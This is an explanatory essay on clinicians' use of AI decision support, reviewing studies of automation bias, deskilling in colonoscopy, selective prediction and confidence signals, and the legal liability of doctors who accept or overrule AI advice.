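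In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table adds the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

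| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, chose the right category only 45.5% of the time when the advice was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. They had advice for every mammogram, so the experiment did not measure their unaided accuracy and cannot separate the benefit of right advice from the harm of wrong advice. The group had only five people, so these figures are also imprecise.

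A smaller study that Sánchez reviews did include unaided reading, and it measured errors of omission. Ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports eye-tracking data showing that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the software had not marked them. Although they had the images and the skill to find the cancers, the lack of a prompt gave them less reason to look.

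Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received versions in which the researchers had deliberately put serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

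Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians were free to ignore the advice, but those given the planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each, on average.

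People defer to other people as well as to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A junior doctor who follows a mistaken consultant makes much the same error, but a program can give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals at once.

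### Fifty mistakes in a thousand cases

Suppose a radiologist reviews 1,000 cases, and the program she uses gets 50 of them wrong. If wrong advice had no effect on her and she was right 80% of the time, she would correct 40 of the 50 mistakes and miss 10. If her accuracy on those cases fell to 45%, about that of the very experienced readers, she would miss 27 or 28. At 20%, like the inexperienced readers, she would miss 40, and those patients would get a wrong result that a radiologist had approved.

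All of these scenarios have the same formal safeguard, one radiologist who approves every case, but it could remove anywhere from one-fifth to four-fifths of the program's 50 mistakes. The reviewer may also change some of the 950 correct results to wrong ones, which this count doesn't include.

These numbers show why the effect matters, but a hospital should not use them to predict its own results. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong after the first ten mammograms, compared with 5% in the example. That many errors might make some radiologists suspicious. A radiologist who sees 19 correct results for every wrong one has less reason to be suspicious and may catch an even smaller share of the errors.

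Other differences could make radiologists seem more easily misled in the laboratory than they are in the clinic. In practice, software probably makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous images, which radiologists also find hard, so 80% may be too high a standard for an unaided reader. No patient depended on the answers in the experiment, and people may take more care when one does. On the other hand, radiologists at work are often tired and interrupted. Sánchez treats the result as evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, not as an estimate of how often it does so in routine screening.

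The MASAI trial gives some idea of the overall effect in real screening. The software's scores and marks may well have led the trial's radiologists to miss some cancers, but too few to outweigh the gain in detection.

### Good advice and the cost of ignoring it

Software has improved doctors' performance in other randomised trials. Sánchez describes two in which it pointed out possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In one, with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In the other, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the extra adenomas were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people went on to develop cancer.

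*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested advice on a less structured task. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, they included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant. One of the three authors works at Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a normal practice, where doctors can use reference books and websites.

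The trial also shows how easy it is to overestimate automation bias. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference could be a sign of over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant. The 38.8% cannot be over-reliance, because those doctors had no advice to follow. Misleading symptoms sometimes lead doctors and software to the same wrong diagnosis, so a hospital that counted every shared mistake as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the problem. It would also expect too much from human review, because a reviewer is unlikely to correct a mistake she would have made on her own.

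Doctors can also give too little weight to good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The researchers suggested that physicians may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they did not test these explanations. Still, a policy that only makes doctors more sceptical of AI could deprive patients of some of the benefit of good advice.

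The two risks can be compared with a rough calculation. Let *e* be the share of cases the software gets wrong, *g* the gain in the doctor's accuracy when the software is right, and *h* the loss when it is wrong. Advice improves accuracy overall if (1 − *e*) × *g* is greater than *e* × *h*. Suppose that right advice adds 5 percentage points and wrong advice takes away 12. If the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the doctor gets about 47 more of the other 950 right and six more of the 50 wrong. With these effects, the advice would help overall as long as the software was wrong in less than about 29% of cases.

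This calculation treats all errors as equal, but six missed cancers could outweigh 47 avoided follow-up scans. Even a clear net benefit doesn't show that the review is meaningful, since most of the gain may come from the software being right. The better remedies for automation bias protect patients from the software's mistakes without making doctors ignore its good advice.

### Training and experience

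In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, 20 hours of training on AI did not prevent the problem. The training may still have helped. Every physician in the trial had taken it, so, as Sánchez points out, nobody knows how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

The evidence that medical experience helps is better, though the studies are small. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was right. Residents in their fourth or fifth year did about equally well either way, at 89.3% and 90.7%. In the cases with cancer, the junior residents' accuracy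 fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was wrong.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Senior residents gave the wrong estimates a median rating of 1, so they had clearly noticed that something was wrong. Junior residents gave the wrong estimates a 3 and the correct ones a 4, so they had some doubts too, but they apparently lacked the knowledge to turn those doubts into a better decision. The residents worked from written descriptions, not images, so the study provides little evidence about whether they would have overlooked something on a scan.

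In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulging arteries, in 20 brain scans. In scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the arteries as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

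Experience seems to protect doctors better in these two studies than in the one by Dratsch and colleagues. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because they used different tasks and presented the advice differently. In all three, inexperienced doctors were easier to mislead. A hospital that relies on its most junior doctor to check the software overnight may therefore have the least protection when nobody else is there to catch a mistake.

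### Explanations

An explanation that a doctor cannot check may do harm by making a wrong answer more persuasive. Sánchez warns that many explanations are approximations, produced by a separate method after the program has given its answer. A tiny change to the input can alter the explanation, and two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same result. According to RSNA, the system that misled the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could display a heatmap, a coloured overlay that appears to show which parts of the image mattered.

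There is also some evidence that explanations help radiologists. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports better results from a study in which four radiologists judged whether suspicious breast lesions were benign or malignant. Four people are too few to show that explanations help radiologists in general.

Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may matter more than the explanation. A doctor can check a mark on a mammogram in a few seconds, but checking a fluent paragraph that argues for a rare disease means repeating much of the diagnostic reasoning. This fits the finding that advice has generally helped more in mammography and colonoscopy than in open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested it directly. Still, it suggests that designers should link every claim in an explanation to the test result,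 image or sentence in the record that supports it, so that a busy doctor can check the source.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

In another approach, called selective prediction, software withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and asks the doctor to decide without them. This seems safe, because a doctor cannot follow advice she has not seen. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether clinicians then decide as they would without any software.

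The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave each nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient may have several of these or none, and each has its own treatment. Clinicians handled the first three cases without the software. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of its predictions or only those it did not withhold. In place of a withheld prediction, the screen showed a message that the model "defers to you".

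The table shows the clinicians' decisions about conditions for which the software's predictions were mostly wrong.

| | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right decision about treatment | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Gave a treatment the patient did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left out a treatment the patient needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions almost eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not help patients who needed treatment and went without it. Out of 100 patients who needed treatment, clinicians left about 31 untreated when they worked without software and 42 when the software withheld its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat may be the more harmful mistake in respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be dangerous.

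Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a hint that the patient did not have the disease. If so, a short warning was not enough to prevent this, because those in this group had to tick a box before starting to confirm that the software might or might not have predicted the condition. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other causes. Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among those who had not. But the clinicians with experience were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so their experience with software may not be the reason.

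A real hospital would probably get worse results, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Their system hid every wrong prediction, and about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. Software used in practice has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it will show the doctor some wrong ones.

It may be safer to withhold all of the software's predictions about a patient than to hide one out of three. ChestLink does something similar when it passes a whole X-ray to a radiologist. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which people saw either all of the software's output or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. It is not yet known whether this would work for patients with respiratory failure.

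### Confidence signals

Software can also indicate how far its advice should be trusted. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, describes a randomised trial of this idea with 72 physicians who had trained in AI. They evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

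Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. Because they saw both signals together, the trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure helped or the coloured light produced the whole benefit.

The traffic light is promising because it gives doctors a reason to look harder at particular cases, which a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not. However, other language models may be better at detecting errors that a researcher planted than errors that a model made on its own. If all three are wrong about a disease in the same way, they may give wrong advice a green light, and the doctor may then trust it more than she would with no signal. Before relying on such a system, a hospital should check how often the green light appears beside the software's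 real mistakes.

### Forming a view first

Doctors could also form their own hypotheses before they see the software's output, then treat the output as one more piece of evidence and investigate if it differs from what they expected, as Sánchez recommends. Of all these remedies, this one offers the best chance of an independent opinion. But it is a proposal, and Sánchez doesn't cite a trial that tested it.

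Some related evidence suggests that the doctor would have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians read the patient's details before seeing any predictions but did not have to record a diagnosis first, and wrong predictions still misled them. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists judged each mammogram before seeing the software's result. The study had good results, but the consensus conference and the extra opinion may have helped as much as having the radiologists judge first.

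Having a doctor write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer also carries a risk, because she may then defend it. Goh and colleagues suggested this as one reason physicians failed to benefit from GPT-4. When her diagnosis differs from the AI's, it may help to make her explain her choice whether she keeps her diagnosis or changes it, so that keeping it takes as much thought as changing it.

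Deciding before consulting the software also takes time. A radiologist who reads every image first saves no reading time, so this approach is no use when the software is meant to rank a queue of scans. But an insurer's doctor deciding whether to refuse a patient's care could easily read the file and record her decision before seeing the program's prediction.

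## The power to overrule: authority, skill and liability

A radiologist reaches the last of her 80 mammograms at 6:30 p.m. The software has marked a small area of the left breast as a likely cancer. She looked at the images before switching on the marks, and she thinks the area is normal tissue that overlaps in this view. Hospital policy gives her the final decision, so she may override the flag.

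A radiologist who is allowed to overrule AI software may still be unable to do it. She might be reprimanded or have to fill out a long form if she disagrees. She might no longer be skilled enough at reading mammograms to trust her own assessment over the software's output. Or she might accept the software's flag because she could be sued if she rejected it and was wrong.

### Permission to depart from an alert

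Nurses have given some of the clearest accounts of doubting an alert but having little power to act on that doubt. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, described one case in The Wall Street Journal's *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (2023). An alert warned that her patient had sepsis. She thought the software had reacted to his blood count, which his leukaemia could explain. Hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an exception, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood for tests, and the alert turned out to be false.

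The Associated Press reported a more dangerous case in *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025). A hospital computer in Nevada flagged an emergency patient for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. The nurse, Adam Hart, realised that the patient was on dialysis and could not safely take that much. His supervisor told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slower infusion only because a nearby doctor stepped in.

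These accounts show that such conflicts happen, but not how often. They also come from nurses who believe they were right, and nurses who ignored a correct alert are unlikely to tell a reporter about it. The same Wall Street Journal article cites a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, an American union. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these, 17% said they could override it, 31% (roughly 80 nurses) said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns on the issue, the question covered staffing as well as care, and nobody checked whether the algorithms were wrong.

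Research on nursing provides little of the missing evidence. Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, found 38 studies of AI in nursing that met their criteria. Twenty-six were qualitative studies or surveys taken at one point in time, and only two were randomised or quasi-experimental. Hospitals could provide better evidence by checking their own records for how often nurses asked to depart from an alert, how often a supervisor agreed, what happened to the patient, and whether anyone was disciplined.

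Hospitals have a reason for strict protocols, because sepsis can kill quickly and a nurse who has seen seven false alarms may dismiss a real one. In the TREWS study, fewer patients died when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But a protocol can require an urgent assessment without requiring treatment. Drawing blood to rule out sepsis was a minor burden on Beebe's patient, whereas giving a dialysis patient a large volume of fluid could have caused serious harm. A protocol could reasonably let a nurse pause the fluid on her own authority while she calls a doctor.

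Doctors usually have more freedom than nurses to overrule AI, but the design of their software can still discourage them from doing so. Suppose a radiologist can recall a woman for more tests with one click, but to dismiss the AI's flag she must write an explanation and find a second reader. This takes five minutes if a second reader is still at work. Her manager receives a monthly count of the flags each radiologist has dismissed. Rejecting six flags that seem wrong to her in one session would take half an hour, and accepting them would take a few seconds, so at half past six in the evening she will probably accept them.

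The hospital could require the same short explanation for either choice. It could also repurpose the monthly count as a safety indicator. Sánchez suggests that rates of disagreement and override may be useful for this, though nobody has validated them. A sudden rise might mean that the software has got worse. A rate near zero might mean that the software is excellent or that staff have stopped checking it, so the hospital would have to look at the cases to find out. If managers set a target for the rate, as naviHealth reportedly did for lengths of stay, the hospital will no longer learn much from it about the software or the staff's checking.

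### The colonoscopy study

Even with full authority, the radiologist needs the skill to tell overlapping tissue from a tumour. Deskilling is the loss of a professional's unaided ability through reliance on a system. The best-known evidence for it in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025).

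In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. As part of a larger trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it, comparing the roughly three months before its introduction with the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

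Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

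A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, and several are plausible here. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

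Five of the 19 doctors, the only women in the group, accounted for about two-thirds of the fall. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. An unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average even when nothing else changes, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large drops at the clinics that started highest.

The results with the software switched on are hard to explain by deskilling alone. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any software. They may have become less attentive even with its help, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been rushing. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so there is no sign that they missed more of the most worrying growths, but these were too rare for a precise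 comparison.

If exposure to AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the evidence that the software helps is also harder to interpret. Trials compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it, often in the same clinic. Budzyń and colleagues point out that exposure to AI may have worsened the unassisted results in some of those trials and made the software look better than it is.

### A Norwegian study that found no loss

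In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test. The two studies' percentages are therefore comparable only within each row of the table.

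| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

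The Norwegian result is a reason to doubt that a few months with AI permanently damages doctors' skills, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using the software on some days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. That would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like, but they may search less carefully if they are used to the software's help. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would not have shown a decline in finding the smallest ones.

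Both studies measured whether doctors found growths without help, but the radiologist at half past six has to decide whether something the software found is real, which neither study tested. A doctor could become worse at searching and remain just as good at judging what the software points out, or the reverse. Researchers could test whether judgment declines by showing radiologists the same false alarms before and after a year of working with the software.

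### Trainees and days without AI

A doctor who learns with the software always on may never acquire the skill to work without it. That would be harder to reverse than a lapse in attention, and hospitals might not notice until the software failed.

The evidence on trainees is limited but not alarming. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of doctors who had trained with AI to that of doctors who had trained without it. Those trained with AI did better on measures of quality. This retrospective study covered only six doctors, so individual talent could easily explain the difference. The seven inexperienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they had learned the basics without AI. They also gained about 17 months' experience between the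 first phase and the last, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

A common proposal is to have clinicians work regularly without AI. A trainee might read a few hundred mammograms unaided before using AI, and an experienced radiologist might read one session a week without it. Sánchez recommends auditing unaided performance, which would at least show whether the skill is declining.

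The Polish clinics already had something close to this arrangement. Nearly half of their colonoscopies after the change took place without AI, and the detection rate fell in those procedures. If AI caused the fall, alternating between aided and unaided procedures did not prevent it. The Norwegian results are weak evidence that longer periods without the software might work better, but patients would then go without its help for longer. None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to different schedules of unaided work. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, and suggest testing techniques that make doctors think for themselves before they accept AI advice.

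When a radiologist practises reading mammograms unaided, the hospital can still protect patients by running the software afterwards. She would commit to her answers before the software checked them, and patients would benefit if it found something she had missed. Reading first saves no time, though, so a hospital short of radiologists may be unable to do it for every session.

### The clinician's bind

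Suppose the radiologist has both the authority and the skill. If she dismisses the flag and the woman does have cancer, the record will show that the software was right and she was wrong. If she accepts the flag and it is wrong, the woman may have an unnecessary biopsy. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes this as a bind in which a doctor who rejects sound advice may face a negligence claim, and one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink" for a system she hardly controls or understands. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in limiting their liability.

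The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, has since identified similar risks. It published its final statement on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The taskforce concluded that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*). The statement is guidance and does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

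A doctor who makes a mistake is not necessarily negligent, however. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the *Bolam* test still applies. Under this test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what she did, provided that their view is logical. The patient must also prove that the mistake caused the harm. If other competent radiologists would have read the area as normal tissue, the radiologist has a good defence even though the software was right. The same test protects her if she reasonably accepts a flag that turns out to be false.

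The bind is therefore weaker than it first appears, but it remains. A doctor with a good defence may still spend years fighting a claim. The standard can also shift as practice changes. If most radiologists come to recall every woman whom the software flags, it will be harder to find a responsible body of radiologists that would not. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) discusses when a validated AI tool becomes established, accessible and integrated enough that professionals can reasonably be expected to consider it. Courts have yet to settle that question. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) warns that without earlier cases on medical AI, neither doctors nor hospitals know what standard they must meet.

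Negligence cases involving AI may be coming. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an output, and to give a reason other than that the software produced it. For the radiologist, a note such as "overlapping tissue, not visible on the second view" would be enough. Writing it would help her in court and make her check the second view.

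### How jurors might see it

Juries decide many malpractice cases in the United States, and researchers have tested how ordinary people might judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults each read one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted its advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, participants did not judge doctors less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

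In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had caught what the radiologist missed, even though the radiologist's mistake was the same. For the lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had caught it, compared with 63.5% when the AI had missed it too. For the brain bleed, the figures were 72.9% and 50.0%.

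Real jurors hear witnesses, see the images and discuss the case, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. English judges decide negligence claims without a jury and may be less swayed. But doctors who expect to be judged this way may change their behaviour before any case reaches court.

Suppose the radiologist rejects 100 flags as wrong over several years, and four of the women turn out to have cancer. Any of those four might sue her. If she had recalled all 100, the four would have been diagnosed sooner, and the other 96 would have had extra tests and some anxiety, but probably no grounds to sue. Fear of being sued therefore gives her a reason to recall every flagged woman. Yet at a 4% chance of cancer, neither the patient whose threshold for a biopsy is 5% nor the one whose threshold is 20% would want one. To protect herself, the radiologist might order a biopsy that a properly informed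 patient would refuse. Sánchez considers it plausible that AI will increase such defensive testing, but calls this an untested hypothesis.

### Who should answer for the harm

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the position that doctors fear in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. They received much of the blame, although years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. A hospital could put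 a radiologist in the same position by letting her skills fade and then relying on her to catch the software's mistakes.

In ITU's text, WHO's experts argued against holding clinicians solely responsible. Clinicians do not control the technology or what it recommends, they may be unable to see how an opaque system reached its answer, and the hospital or someone else may have chosen the system for them. But the experts did not want to exempt clinicians altogether. They thought doing so would encourage automation bias, because people who are never answerable for following a machine have less reason to question it.

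Both concerns are sound, and they support holding each party responsible for what it could have prevented. If an update made the software mark normal tissue as cancer, the developer was in the best position to test for that error. The hospital decides how many mammograms one radiologist reads in a day and whether a second reader is available. The radiologist is responsible for examining each image properly, as long as the hospital has left her enough time.

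Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, think the structure of English negligence law makes courts likely to hold clinicians solely negligent. Phillips is more hopeful, since a court could blame both a hospital that deployed the software carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its accuracy. These views are compatible if Phillips is describing what courts could do, and Fotheringham and Smith what they probably will do. Doctors clearly owe their patients a duty of care, but a patient who sues a software company may first have to prove that the company owed one too.

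Patients also have trouble using the law on defective products, which would spare them from proving that anyone was careless. Courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Phillips notes that the taskforce's draft would cover AI built into a physical product, such as a smart fridge. A patient might therefore be able to use the Act if the faulty software came inside the X-ray machine but not if the hospital bought it separately, a distinction that is hard to justify. The Law Commission is reviewing these rules and is expected to consult the public in the second half of 2026, according to Medical Protection. Contracts can shift the risk further from the developer. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that some AI suppliers include clauses that limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems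 perform.

Clyde & Co notes that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, which means that a trust remains responsible even when it hands the work to someone else. A patient can therefore sue the trust without first working out whether the radiologist or the software company was at fault. This also eases the bind for the radiologist, because her employer would normally pay the compensation, but she could still face an investigation by the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors. Medical Protection wants further protection for the NHS, and for clinicians who pay for their own cover, when a defective AI product causes the harm. It adds that changes to how responsibility is shared should not unduly delay patients' compensation. The health department replied that NHS Resolution is drafting guidance on liability and AI, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians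 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

The radiologist's hospital could give her more time, which legal reform would not do. A screening mammogram can usually wait until morning, so the hospital could let her mark it as disputed, write one sentence about what she sees, and leave it for a colleague who has not seen her opinion or the AI's. She would not have to either recall the woman for tests she thinks are unnecessary or dismiss the AI's finding and defend that decision alone. If the colleague also saw normal tissue, the woman could avoid the extra tests, and the radiologist would have evidence that another competent doctor agreed with her.

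## Letting software act without approval of each case

People who want a clinician to approve every case usually argue that someone must be answerable for each medical decision, that only case-by-case approval ensures this, and that approval removes more errors than it adds. If all three claims are true, software may prepare an order for a doctor to release (A2 on Liu and Liu's scale) but should never send one itself.

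The first claim is hard to dispute, because if a drug harms a patient, someone has to explain the decision and pay for the damage, and a program can't do either. The other two claims are about what approval achieves in practice, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

### Standing orders and audit

A standing order is a doctor's written instruction that lets nurses or pharmacists treat anyone who meets its conditions. A nurse might give a flu vaccine to every adult who has no allergy to it, and the doctor who signed the order never hears about most of these patients. The doctor is still responsible for the order, and the nurse for following it properly. Utah already gives pharmacists a similar freedom with prescriptions. They may provide an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or for the quantity last dispensed, according to a policy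 memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).

Defenders of case-by-case approval can fairly reply that, under standing orders, a person still meets each patient. The nurse may notice that a man who qualifies for the vaccine has a fever, while a program may be limited to the questions in its protocol. Standing orders therefore show that a doctor can be responsible for a decision without approving it individually, but they don't show that patients are safe when no person sees them.

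Auditing a random sample of cases fills part of this gap, because it lets doctors answer for how well a program works overall, though not for its handling of each patient.

Having a person approve each case also doesn't guarantee useful accountability. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed refusals without opening the files. Whoever is accountable to a harmed patient needs to be someone who set the software's limits, sees its results, can switch it off and has the money or insurance to pay.

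### Errors removed and errors added

The third claim can be written as an inequality. Suppose a program gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of those mistakes but changes a share *s* of the right answers to wrong ones. Approval reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*.

If software gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and a reviewer corrects 45% of those mistakes, the reviewer would cancel out that benefit by changing about 2.4% of the 950 right answers to wrong ones. If a better program gets only 10 cases wrong, the same reviewer corrects four or five, and changing fewer than 0.5% of the right answers to wrong ones would cancel that out. Approval therefore becomes less valuable as software improves, even if the reviewer stays equally alert, which is unlikely when mistakes are rare. Errors also differ in severity. Wrongly holding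 back a renewal may make the patient wait a day, while catching a dangerous dose may save a life.

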